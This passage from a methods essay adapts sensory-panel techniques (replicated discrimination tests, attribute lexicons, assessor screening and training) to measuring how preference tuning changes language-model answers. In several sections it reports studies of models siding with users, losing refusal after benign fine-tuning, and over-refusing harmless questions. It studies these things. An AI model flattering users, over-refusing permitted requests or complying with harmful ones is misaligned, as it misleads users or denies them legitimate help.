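| 8 | 64 | 38 | 27 | 21 |
| 20 | 160 | 55 | 33 | 24 |
| No limit | – | 80 | 40 | 27 |

The last row is the number of assessors divided by γ. With a γ of 0.2, eight people can never provide the equivalent of more than 40 independent judgements, however much they read. *Replicated tetrad simulations for sensitivity quantification and panelist selection*, by Castura, Ennis and Christensen, simulated panels of 10 to 20 people and rarely found a γ above 0.3. Real readers may differ more than these simulated tasters. sensR also offers a version of the model that corrects for guessing, but its γ describes the probability of discriminating and shouldn't be used in this formula.

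In a similarity test, ignoring γ can make a model look safer than it is. If the true difference is as large as the limit, assessors can differ in how well they perceive it, so Kunert and Meyners' argument no longer applies. If the eight assessors complete eight triangle tests each and the limit is again 30% discriminators, then under the binomial calculation the models pass with up to 27 correct answers out of 64, and the risk of a wrong pass is just under 5%. With a γ of 0.2, the scores vary more from panel to panel and the risk is about 14%.

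*Equivalence and non‐inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* (2023) offers a similarity test that remains valid with repeated answers and is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The loss of power is moderate as long as the number of repeats isn't excessive. But the test doesn't add information to the panel's answers. To match the 66 independent answers needed for a 30% limit, eight assessors would each have to complete about 43 tests if γ is 0.1, and no number of tests would be enough if γ is 0.2.

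### What the result applies to

Suppose the team has done all this correctly and its assessors can tell the models apart. It might now make any of three claims:

- This checkpoint changed. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and the claim covers only the two copies the team tested, on the prompts it used.
- This tuning recipe causes the change. If the team repeated the tuning with the same data and settings, the new model would show the change too.
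- The change holds for other prompts. Users who ask different questions would meet it as well.

The panel's result supports only the claim about the checkpoint. That may be all a developer needs before a launch, since users get that particular checkpoint. A researcher who wants to say what a preference dataset does to a model needs more than one training run.

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on each of five harmless datasets, three times with different seeds, and measured how often each resulting model complied with harmful requests. Compliance rates across the three runs of the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 percentage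 points and by as much as 26. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened when compliance rose by at least 10 points, and in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs met that threshold while others didn't. Each model always gave its most likely answer, so randomness in generating the answers can't explain these differences. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, rather than preference tuning.

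In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey opinions and measured how often each sided with one of two political groups. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the typical standard deviation between three seeds was 2.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding direct preference optimization reduced it to between 1.2 and 2.3 points, while adding a form of reinforcement learning instead raised it to 6.4 points in two of the three models. Preference tuning is therefore not always erratic, but its variability depends on the method. Multiple-choice opinions may also vary less than the manner of free-form answers.

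Some of a model's qualities also depend more on the seed than others do. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three versions reasoned in Greek, but their accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the share of answers missing the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. Someone with only the second version would have concluded that the recipe damages the model's formatting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that detecting even a 6.3-point effect on accuracy would take about 11 seeds per recipe.

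A team making a claim about its recipe therefore has to treat the training run as the unit of analysis, just as it treats the set of texts as the unit when assessors share texts. Adding assessors makes the measurement of one run more precise but provides no information about the next run. If the team predicts more lecturing and counts only the direction of the change, five runs out of five have to show an increase for the result to be significant. Chance alone would produce that 3.1% of the time.

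Even with more runs, the team can't tell whether the preferences caused the change or any further training would have. Kirouane and Petrocheilos faced a similar question and trained a control version with random rewards. With real rewards, the share of answers in the wrong format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control's share stayed flat. For preference tuning, the team could do the equivalent by assigning the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random in one run. If that model also lectures more, the annotators' preferences didn't cause the change.

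The claim about other prompts depends on how the team chose its 60 prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's repeated answers to the same question from the noise due to which questions a test contains. Averaging over many answers to each question reduces only the noise in the answers. Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise from the choice of questions, because a question hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

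On most of the benchmarks Wang examined, once both models had the same questions, the noise from sampling answers was larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so collecting several answers per question greatly improved the comparison. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, but a team running a reading panel can always write or sample another prompt, and reading an answer to a new prompt takes no longer than reading a second answer to an old one. The earlier factor applies here too, with prompts in place of assessors. If γ is 0.2 between prompts, 60 tests on 60 prompts count as 60 independent tests, but 60 tests on 20 prompts count as 43, and 60 tests on 6 prompts count as only 21.

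The test prompts also need to resemble the prompts the claim is about. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained towards opposite groups' opinions were 63 percentage points apart on reworded training questions, but 29 points apart on questions the training hadn't covered. A team that takes its test prompts from the tuning data could therefore see a change about twice as large as the one most users would see. To measure what users will see, it should sample real requests at random and leave out any that appeared in the tuning data. Its 20 refusal prompts are still useful for detecting a change in how the assistant declines requests, but not for estimating how often users will encounter that change.

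## Attribute lexicons: naming what changed

A discrimination test can show that readers notice a difference between two models, but a developer needs to know which quality changed before deciding whether to accept the change. Sensory panels use a lexicon for this, an agreed list of attributes such as bitterness in coffee or apology in a refusal. Each attribute has a definition, a scale and reference samples, which are fixed examples of particular points on the scale.

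### What makes a good attribute

According to Suwonsichon (2019), in *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products*, the terms in a lexicon should not express liking, should each cover a single quality, should not overlap, and should together capture all the differences between the products. For model answers, that translates into four tests of an attribute:

1. Assessors who read the same answer give it similar scores.
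2. Some answers score higher than others.
3. No other attribute on the list measures the same thing.
4. An assessor can give a high score without approving or disapproving of the answer.

The attribute "helpful" fails the first and last tests. An answer can be helpful because it is accurate, complete, kind or short, so two assessors who notice the same things may still score it 4 and 8. A high score also expresses approval, so it has the same weakness as a preference vote.

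People use "natural" to mean different things, though it looks more descriptive. The copy-editors in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* had to settle whether "fluency" meant natural-sounding language or correct grammar. Most disagreements in their pilot round were about terminology and labelling strategy rather than the passages themselves.

The usual measure of agreement on labels is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

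where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. It has the same form as the correction for guessing in a discrimination test. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa is much harsher than a raw percentage when a label is rare. If two assessors each find an apology in 2 of 50 refusals, and only one of those refusals is the same, they agree on 96% of the refusals but kappa is only 0.48.

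After the pilot, three of the copy-editors judged whether whole texts were "slop", a popular word for low-quality machine writing. The kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. The label "tone" scored 0.01, and none of the seven labels on the final list scored above 0.18. The researchers put more trust in AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to how common a label is. On AC1, factuality, bias, density and coherence passed 0.5, but tone reached only 0.24. Yet the editors mostly highlighted the same passages, with an overlap of 0.64 to 0.80 between pairs, so they noticed much the same problems but labelled them differently.

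"Tone" may have caused trouble partly because it combined four earlier codes: fluency, verbosity, word complexity and tone itself. Agreement is much better on narrow features. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) coded how models refuse, using features such as whether a refusal contains an apology. Two coders working independently on 100 answers reached an average kappa of 0.953. Both had co-written the paper and worked on the definitions, so newcomers would probably agree less often.

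### How a panel builds the list

The first step is to collect samples that vary as much as the products do. For *Development of a "living" lexicon for descriptive sensory analysis of brewed coffee*, Chambers, Sanchez and colleagues (2016) used 105 coffees from 14 countries. They started with 13 from one region of Colombia, then added 45 commercial coffees and 27 that suppliers thought might have unusual notes. They kept the last 20 to check the finished list. They also brewed at different strengths, which can bring out different attributes.

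Smaller sets of samples can be enough when the question is narrow. Suwonsichon's review includes studies that used 4 to 15 to describe the effect of a particular ingredient or process. But a list built from few samples is likely to be incomplete. One soy sauce lexicon already had 58 terms when another panel found seven new flavours in a subcategory called seasoning soy sauce.

The invented team is comparing only two models, but it doesn't yet know what changed. It therefore collects 40 answers from several models, including both of its own, using prompts that aren't among its 60 test prompts. For some answers, it instructs the model to be curt, gushing or preachy, much as the coffee researchers varied the strength of the brew.

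Next, the assessors list words freely. In *Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling*, Talens, Lago and colleagues (2024) had eight assessors, the same number as the invented team, describe plant-based meatballs. Each assessor wrote words on sticky notes alone before the group put the notes on a board and discussed them, so the first person to speak couldn't set the vocabulary for everyone. Generating the words took two one-hour sessions out of thirteen, and the final list had 14 descriptors.

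For text, the slop researchers did something similar by asking 19 people with expertise in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define slop and list its characteristics. They drew 15 codes from the answers and merged them into the final seven. Language models can propose attributes too, but the assessors still have to agree on what the words mean.

Merging and pruning come next. "Preachy", "moralising" and "like a sermon" can become one attribute, and "helpful" and "annoying" can go because they are verdicts. Food panels often prune by a numerical rule. In *Sensory-Guided Establishment of Sensory Lexicon and Investigation of Key Flavor Components*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) began with 55 descriptors for goji berry pulp and kept 17, dropping every term with an M-value below 0.200. The M-value is

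$$M = \sqrt{F \times I}$$

where $F$ is how often assessors use the term, as a share of all opportunities, and $I$ is the average strength they give it, as a share of the maximum. "Acetic acid" survived narrowly, at 0.207.

That rule works for describing how goji pulp usually tastes, but not for finding side effects. If a moral lecture appears in 5% of answers at 60% of full strength, its M-value is 0.17, so the rule would drop it, even though it may be the change the developer is worried about. The rule would also keep a quality that is equally strong in every answer and so can't distinguish one answer from another. A team looking for a behavioural shift should keep rare attributes that matter and drop only words that nobody can define or that duplicate others.

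The team should merge attributes only when their definitions coincide. Correlated scores are not enough, because tuning could change one attribute without the other. For example, if the baseline model apologises whenever it lectures, the two scores will rise and fall together, but tuning could remove the apologies and leave the lectures.

The panel then writes definitions and fixes the scales with reference samples. Sometimes assessors can't agree on a scale, and a count works better. In *Textural and physicochemical predictors of sensory texture and sweetness of boiled plantain*, Kouassi, Assemand and colleagues (2020) found that their 13 panellists perceived chewiness differently, so the researchers had them count chews before swallowing and adjusted for each person's habits.

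Finally, the panel tries the lexicon on new samples. The panel scored 50 of the coffee lexicon's 110 attributes in the final 20 coffees. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend finding and testing stock phrases on separate samples of model answers. If the team tries 40 candidate words on one batch of answers from two identical models, about two words will separate the models at the 5% level by luck. Both would pass again if the team retested them on the same batch.

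### A worked lexicon for model answers

The invented team ends up with ten attributes, each scored from 0 to 10. Five apply to all answers. The reference samples below are replies to a user who missed a sister's birthday dinner because of work and asks whether that was wrong.

| Attribute | Definition | Low | High | Reference sample (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendliness, or concern for the user's feelings | Deals only with the matter at hand | Expresses care repeatedly | "That sounds like a painful evening. I'm here if you want to talk." (8) |
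| Praise | Approval of the user's question, character or ability | None | Effusive compliments | "What a thoughtful question. It takes real maturity to ask it." (8) |
| Siding with the user | How far the answer accepts the user's side or plan | Rejects it | Endorses it without reservation | "You did nothing wrong. Your sister should have understood." (10) |
| Formality | Use of official wording over everyday wording | Like a text to a friend | Like a letter from a bank | "It would be advisable to contact your sister at the earliest opportunity." (9) |
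| Padding | Share of words that repeat, announce or delay the content | Every word is needed | Almost none are | "There are many factors to consider in a situation like this. So, all things considered, call your sister." (8) |

The other five describe refusal manner. Here the user has asked for a forged doctor's note to get a day off work.

| Attribute | Definition | Low | High | Reference sample (score) |
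|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | How plainly the answer states that the model won't do the task | The user has to infer it | Nobody could miss it | "Doctor's notes usually come from a clinic after an appointment." (1) |
| Apology | Regret about declining | None | Repeated or intense regret | "Sorry, I can't write that." (3) |
| Specific reason | How closely the stated reason fits this request | No reason | Names the act and its likely consequence | "A forged note could get you dismissed, and it misuses a doctor's name." (9) |
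| Lecturing | Telling the user that the request is wrong or how to behave | None | Mostly moral instruction | "Faking a note is dishonest. You should take responsibility and tell your employer the truth." (9) |
| Alternative help | Usable help with what the user needs | None | Solves the problem another way | "You could write: 'I need a personal day on Friday. Could we arrange cover?'" (8) |

The samples and scores are invented, and a working panel would agree on its own samples and scores. It would also need at least two samples per attribute, one near each end of the scale. Using the same request for every sample helps assessors concentrate on the quality that differs.

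"Siding with the user" isn't strictly a matter of tone, but without it the panel could miss the kind of change that OpenAI's testers failed to name in April 2025. Assessors score how far the answer agrees with the user, not whether it should. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction for stock phrasing. Their review sorts it into seven categories, including routine praise, canned empathy and formulaic contrasts, and pairs each with a question about context. They recommend reporting how often a pattern occurs separately from how often it is unwarranted. If 30 of 60 answers open with praise and assessors judge 12 of those openings unwarranted, the two figures are 50% and 20%.

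### Length and concision

A computer can count words, so a panel shouldn't spend time estimating length. Concision depends on how many of those words the content needs. In the reference sample for padding, only three of the 18 words, "call your sister", give any advice. The other 15 (83%) are padding, so the sample scores 8.

Suppose a baseline answer has 100 words, 20 of them padding. A tuned answer with 200 words, 40 of them padding, is twice as long but equally concise, because it also has twice as much content. A tuned answer with 150 words, 70 of them padding, has the same content as the baseline but is much less concise. A developer who looked only at word counts would worry more about the 200-word answer.

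It is hard to decide what the content needs, because an explanation that a beginner depends on is padding to an expert. Before generating any answers, the team can write one sentence about the intended reader for each prompt and list the points an adequate answer should cover. The team doesn't count sympathy, praise and apologies as padding, because they have their own scales and would otherwise raise two scores at once.

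### Refusal rate and refusal manner

Li and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for separating whether a model refuses from how it refuses. They first code what the answer delivers, which may differ from what the model says, since it can apologise for being unable to help and then help anyway. They code the reason and the wording only for answers that don't do the task. The model may give no reason, or it may cite an inability, a company policy or an ethical objection. The wording features include apology, empathy, a negative judgment of the request and an alternative, and the coders distinguish offering an alternative from providing one.

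They applied the scheme to 16 models, each of which answered the same 200 harmful prompts. The models complied, fully or partly, 21% of the time. Their refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moralising. The models softened them mainly by offering or supplying a safer alternative, with little apology or sympathy. A panel should therefore leave room at the top of its lecturing scale, because it will hardly register an increase if the baseline model's typical refusals already score 9.

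Assessors can record the reason a model gives for refusing as a category rather than a point on a scale, because reasons such as policy and inability have no natural order. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five such categories. It reports that altering models' internal activity in different ways changed the mix of refusal types, which a simple count of refusals can't show.

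A change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in its manner of refusing. Suppose the baseline model declines ten serious requests with a lecture and ten mild ones without. After tuning, the model helps with the mild requests and declines the serious ones as before. The share of refusals that contain a lecture rises from 50% to 100%. The team should therefore compare manner only on requests that both models decline, and report the refusal rates separately.

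The two can also influence each other in training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale that explains the problem. They fine-tuned four models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary instructions, and tested them on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless questions in one test set when trained on the statement and rationale together, and with 71% when trained on the rationale alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% on both main test sets.

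Moving the stock statement from the beginning of the example refusals to the end raised compliance with the harmless questions from 39% to 60%. Replacing it with "Thank you for asking!" raised compliance only to 44%, so the repeated opening seems to cause much of the drop in compliance even when it contains no refusal. Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that preference tuning has the same effect. Even so, a developer who changes how a model declines should check whether the change also affects which requests it declines.

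Their rationale-only models also refuse without using phrases like "I can't". A program that searches for such phrases would count those refusals as compliance, and assessors would score them low on directness.

### Rating every attribute or ticking a list

Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, which Stone and Joel Sidel introduced in 1974, gets the most information out of a lexicon. The panel develops the vocabulary in its own words, and then each assessor, working alone, rates every attribute of every sample several times. Only differences between samples matter, so an assessor who generally gives high scores doesn't distort the results. If one assessor rates the warmth of the two models 4 and 5 and another rates it 7 and 8, both report an increase of one point.

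Suppose the eight assessors each rate fresh answers from both models, and their average increases in warmth are 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3, 1.0, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.41, which gives a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.3. Testing ten attributes this way, however, would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the attributes were independent and nothing had changed. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%. The 99.5% interval for warmth runs from 0.4 to 1.6, so the increase is still significant.

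Rating with a lexicon is slow. After weeks of training, each assessor has to give 20 ratings for every pair of refusals they read. The scores are also specific to the panel that gave them, so a team should have one panel rate both models instead of comparing scores from different panels. *The Complexity of Chinese Cereal Vinegar Flavor* says that trained people who use a lexicon properly will give the same sample the same score wherever they live, which seems optimistic for vinegar and more so for a model's responses.

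The check-all-that-apply method is much quicker. Assessors tick every term on the list that fits the answer, and the analysis then compares how often they tick each term for the two models. Suppose assessors read both models' answers to 60 prompts, one assessor per prompt. They tick "lectures the user" for only the tuned answer on 14 prompts and for only the baseline answer on 4. On the other 42 prompts the ticks agree, so they provide no evidence of a change. If the tuning had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur 3% of the time.

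The method doesn't record intensity. If every refusal already contains one sentence of moral advice and tuning expands it to a paragraph, assessors will tick the same box before and after. An empty box may also mean only that the assessor didn't consider the term. In a variant called rate-all-that-apply, assessors score each term they tick. Another variant adds a scale from "too little" through "just about right" to "too much", and *Combination of the Check-All-That-Apply (CATA) Method and Just-About-Right (JAR) Scale* found that it distinguished Korean rice wines better than ticking alone. But "too much" reflects what the taster wants, so plain scores suit a descriptive panel better.

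The number of terms people tick also depends on who they are. *Differences in Astringency Subqualities Evaluated by Consumers and Trained Assessors* found that the two groups ticked terms for the same wines at rates that differed by 38% on average. According to *Cricket-Enriched Oat Biscuit*, grouping the terms under headings can also increase how often people use them. Neither effect is a problem as long as the same people use the same form for both models.

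For the invented team, ticking makes sense as a first pass over all 60 prompts. The team can then have the panel rate new answers on the few attributes that seem to have changed.

### Changes that are not on the list

A lexicon can miss side effects because they are unplanned, and a fixed list contains only what somebody thought of. If tuning makes the model end every answer with a question, none of the ten attributes will capture that change.

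Chambers and colleagues call their coffee lexicon "living" because they expect others to add to it. They also describe a way to catch unexpected attributes without scoring all 110 every time. In their check on the last 20 coffees, the panel always scored 35 common terms and had the rest on a tick list. A panelist who noticed blueberry, for example, would tick it and then score it. The invented team can do the same by always scoring its ten attributes and using a longer tick list of words left over from the free listing.

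A tick list contains only attributes the team has already named, so the team should also hold a round of open comments. This round works best before the assessors see the lexicon, because afterwards they will tend to look for what is on it. For example, if three of the eight assessors independently write that one set of answers keeps ending with questions, the team adds that attribute to the lexicon and scores it on fresh answers.

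An untargeted discrimination test, such as a tetrad test, is a further safeguard. If assessors can tell the models apart but no listed attribute differs, the list may be incomplete. Failing to tell them apart doesn't show that the list is complete, because a small tetrad test can easily miss a real difference. The comments are likely to be more useful than the test, since they can reveal what to look for.

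An incomplete list can also distort the scores for the attributes it includes. Someone who tastes a drink with a strong strawberry aroma but has only a sweetness scale may express the aroma by rating the drink sweeter. Sensory scientists call this dumping, and Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, examined how it inflates ratings. Similarly, an assessor who notices many more headings in a model's answers but has no scale for layout might rate the answers as more formal, and the developer would then try to fix the formality instead of the layout.

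An experiment with cream cakes suggests that the damage may be limited. In *Dumping effects measured in cream cakes*, people rated the saltiness of nine cakes that differed in salt and ham. One group had only a saltiness scale, another had four scales and a third had eight. Saltiness ratings differed significantly between the groups, but the rated differences between cakes did not. Comparing two products may therefore be safer than interpreting either score alone. However, the group with one scale was untrained, while the researchers had selected the other two for tasting ability, so the number of scales may not explain the whole difference in ratings.

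The comparison is less safe if tuning adds a quality that the baseline never shows, because assessors would then dump it onto the other scales only for the tuned answers. Adding scales for everything isn't the solution either, because people with too many options can end up ticking them all. In *Characterizing dynamic sensory properties of nonnutritive sweeteners with temporal check-all-that-apply (TCATA)*, Reyes, Castura and Hayes (2016) gave people six terms for describing sweeteners. When a sweetener had an unfamiliar side-taste, some people ticked all six, which the researchers call smearing.

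The team can reduce both problems by adding an eleventh scale labelled "something else", with a space for assessors to name the attribute. Assessors can then record the headings there, and the developer learns about them.

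## Trained assessors: selection, training and checks

A lexicon works only if the assessors apply it consistently, so food companies test people before they join a panel, train them, and keep checking their scores.

### A measuring instrument made of people

A trained panel is a measuring instrument and doesn't have to represent customers. It should give a sample the same score each time and give different scores to samples that differ.

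Ares and Varela argue in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* that people can't really behave like instruments. An assessor has to turn a sensation into an impression, hold it in memory and convert it into a number, and the design of the test affects the result. A single score is therefore less informative than the difference between two scores from the same panel.

Another objection is that trained assessors may detect differences that nobody else would notice. If a sensitive panel judges two products to be similar, a company can be fairly confident that customers won't notice a difference either. But if the panel finds a difference, the company still has to ask ordinary customers whether they notice it or care.

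A trained panel can also miss something customers notice. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos made from the same coffee in different machines. Trained assessors, who have learned to judge each quality separately, might rate them equally bitter, while ordinary drinkers find one far more bitter because its foam feels different. Similarly, a trained panel could give two refusals identical scores for apology, reason and lecturing, yet users might find one insulting because the lecture comes first.

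Ares and Varela conclude that ordinary consumers can replace trained assessors in most situations. They make an exception for quality control, and they expect trained assessors to do better when differences are subtle. A developer who checks every tuning run for side effects is doing something close to quality control, so the case for a trained panel is fairly strong.

### Choosing assessors with known differences

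The most direct way to screen candidates is to give them samples that the organisers know are different. Tang, Xi and colleagues (2019), in *Chemical and Sensory Characterization of Cabernet Sauvignon Wines*, tested how well 40 regular participants in wine evaluations could identify odours, remember flavours and describe them, and kept 12.

General tests of ability are not enough to select assessors. For *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements* (2025), Delompré, Martin and colleagues tested 23 candidates' senses of taste and smell in two one-hour sessions, and all 23 passed. After four months of training, seven of them still couldn't rate similar products well enough to join the final panel.

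The invented team can't screen people with its baseline and tuned models, because it doesn't yet know whether they differ. It can create known differences by instructing one model to answer the same request with and without a moral lecture. Each candidate then reads 20 pairs of answers and picks the preachier one in each. With a pass mark of 16, 0.6% of people who guess will pass, compared with 96% of people who are right nine times out of ten. A test with five pairs and a pass mark of four would let through 19% of guessers.

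Candidates also have to pay attention. In an online experiment for *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues asked participants three questions about what they had just read and excluded 33 of 291 people for wrong answers.

The team must finish screening assessors before the real test. If the two models are identical, eight assessors who each take three triangle tests can only guess. If the team then keeps the four with the best scores, those four will average about 52% correct, although the chance rate is 33%, and the team will mistake them for its most sensitive assessors.

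### Five experienced readers and 300 articles

Carefully selected readers can be excellent even without training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to decide whether articles were written by a human or a language model, and never told them which answers were right.

The 300 articles were English non-fiction, in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. Readers saw the articles in random order, without titles. They labelled each one as human- or machine-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and explained their decision in a paragraph.

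Five freelancers read the first batch. Four had either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. On average, these four identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, so they did little better than chance. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The fifth freelancer, who edited model-written text every day, was almost always right.

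Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten native English speakers who worked in editing or writing, used language models often and had edited model output. The recruits took a test of five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five got at least four right and went on to read the whole first batch, and four of those scored at least 90%. These four and the original top performer became the five experts.

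The experts identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the first batch and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones. These figures overstate their ability somewhat, because four of them had qualified by doing well on the same batch. But the other four batches were new to them, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

The table shows results for the three batches in which the researchers had not disguised the machine-written articles. Each cell gives the share of machine-written articles identified and, in brackets, the share of human-written articles mislabelled.

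| Who decided | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (0%) |
| Expert 2 | 96.7% (0%) | 80.0% (30%) | 90.0% (10%) |
| Expert 3 | 86.7% (6.7%) | 100% (0%) | 16.7% (0%) |
| GPT-4o with the experts' guide | 100% (10%) | 100% (13.3%) | 86.7% (6.7%) |
| o1 with the experts' guide | 86.7% (0%) | 43.3% (0%) | 6.7% (0%) |

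Expert 3 identified every article by Claude but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro, which was a new kind of model at the time. The expert had started to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The panel's vote remained accurate because the other four experts each identified at least 90% of the o1-pro articles.

A panel's vote works best when its members make different mistakes. If the five experts' errors had been independent, their individual error rates would have produced one or two wrong votes in 300, which is close to the actual result. The experts also relied on different clues. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another checked whether quotations sounded natural, and a third paid attention to the flow of the article.

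Russell and colleagues suggest training experts to use all of these clues. That might make each reader more accurate, but it could also make them all fail together when a new model no longer shows a familiar habit. The invented team could let assessors find their own clues for discrimination tests, and standardise their judgements only for descriptive ratings, where everyone must mean the same thing by a term such as "lecturing".

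The researchers also paid the experts to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guide, and gave it to two language models with instructions to explain their decisions. GPT-4o identified most machine-written articles but mislabelled more human ones than the experts' vote did. With the guide, o1 missed nearly all the o1-pro articles. The experts may have been unable to put everything they noticed into words, or the models may have been unable to apply the guide. Both models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

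The study shows that some people can do this task extremely well, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers looked for people who resembled their top performer. Telling a human from a machine is probably easier than telling a model from its tuned version, because the two versions write in mostly the same way. A panel for preference tuning might need training even if its members were as good as these five.

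### Training with reference samples

Published food panels differ widely in how much training they receive. Examples include the supplement and wine panels, and the panels in *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* by López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019) and *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026).

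| Panel | Product | Final number of assessors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delompré and colleagues | Effervescent supplements | 16 | One hour a week for four months |
| López-López and colleagues | Black olives | 14 | Two hours a week for two months, then a month of practice with the scale |
| Lee and colleagues | Café latte | 8 | About 48 hours over three months |
| Tang and colleagues | Red wine | 12 | 90 hours |

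The supplement panel's training had four stages, which a reading panel could copy:

1. Assessors matched coded samples to the terms in the lexicon until they knew what each term meant. Readers could match short refusals to "apology", "specific reason" and the other attributes.
2. They put four or five samples in order of intensity. Readers could rank five refusals from least to most preachy.
3. They scored samples on a scale with a reference sample at each end.
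4. They rated three similar products three times each, under the same conditions as the real test. Readers could rate answers from three models that aren't part of the comparison.

How much training assessors need for text is unknown. In food research, according to Ares and Varela, the first few sessions bring the largest gains in discrimination and agreement, but they also cite several studies in which training didn't improve discrimination. This may be partly because the skill is narrow. In one line of research, trained assessors were no better than consumers at telling unfamiliar samples apart. The team should therefore train its assessors on answers much like those in the real test, such as refusals that it has instructed the baseline model to write in different manners.

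### Does feedback help people who read model text?

Feedback seems to help readers when there is a right answer. Milička and colleagues randomly assigned 254 native Czech speakers to two groups and showed each person 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a human wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, and the other learned their results only at the end.

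The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group. If each pair counts as a directional paired test, these accuracies correspond to a d′ of 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Only the group with feedback improved during the experiment, and its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair.

Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, people were wrong more than half the time when they reported the highest confidence. Some were consistently wrong, probably because they started with a false idea of how models write and had no feedback to correct it. A team that gives more weight to assessors who report high confidence could therefore make its results worse.

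Rating an attribute is different because there is no independently correct score for how much an answer lectures. Trainers can only compare an assessor's score with the reference samples, the rest of the panel or an expert. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) compared assessors with experts in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. Three clinical experts defined 20 attributes of conversations about mental health, including how directive a model's reply is. Seven graduate students in psychology and related programmes coded a shared set of replies, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and then coded independently again.

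The reviewers who stayed on the panel matched the experts' scores 78.8% of the time, with average kappas of about 0.65 to 0.67. The copy-editors who labelled "slop" had kappas of no more than 0.18 on any label. The clinical reviewers' version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which favours them in this comparison, but the result still suggests that people can learn to apply a detailed scheme to model answers. The study had no group that coded twice without attending the workshop, so it can't show how much the workshop contributed.

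Long training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues trained 24 linguistics students for a semester to classify sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging people's behaviour or evaluating things, but the students still didn't reach high agreement. They had practised in pairs and discussed difficult examples in class, but the course left no time for them to go through their disagreements and revise. The result doesn't show that training was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison, none of the students were native English speakers, and the three categories often overlap.

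These experiments measured different things, but together they suggest that short rounds of practice with immediate correction work better than long instruction in theory. The reviewers in the clinical study also had fixed scoring points for each attribute, which a lexicon with reference samples would provide for a panel.

### Three checks on an assessor's scores

After training, the team needs to check each assessor's discrimination (whether they can tell samples apart), repeatability (whether they give the same sample a similar score twice) and agreement with the rest of the panel.

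Suppose four assessors score three refusals for lecturing, on a scale from 0 to 10. Refusal X has no lecture, Y has a short one and Z has a long one. A week later, the assessors score the same refusals again under new codes.

| Assessor | X | Y | Z | Gap between average scores for X and Z | Typical error | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 5.0 | 0.58 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 5.5 | 0.58 | 45.5 |
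| 3 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 8, 9 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 3 | 5, 5 | 0.0 | 1.47 | 0.1 |

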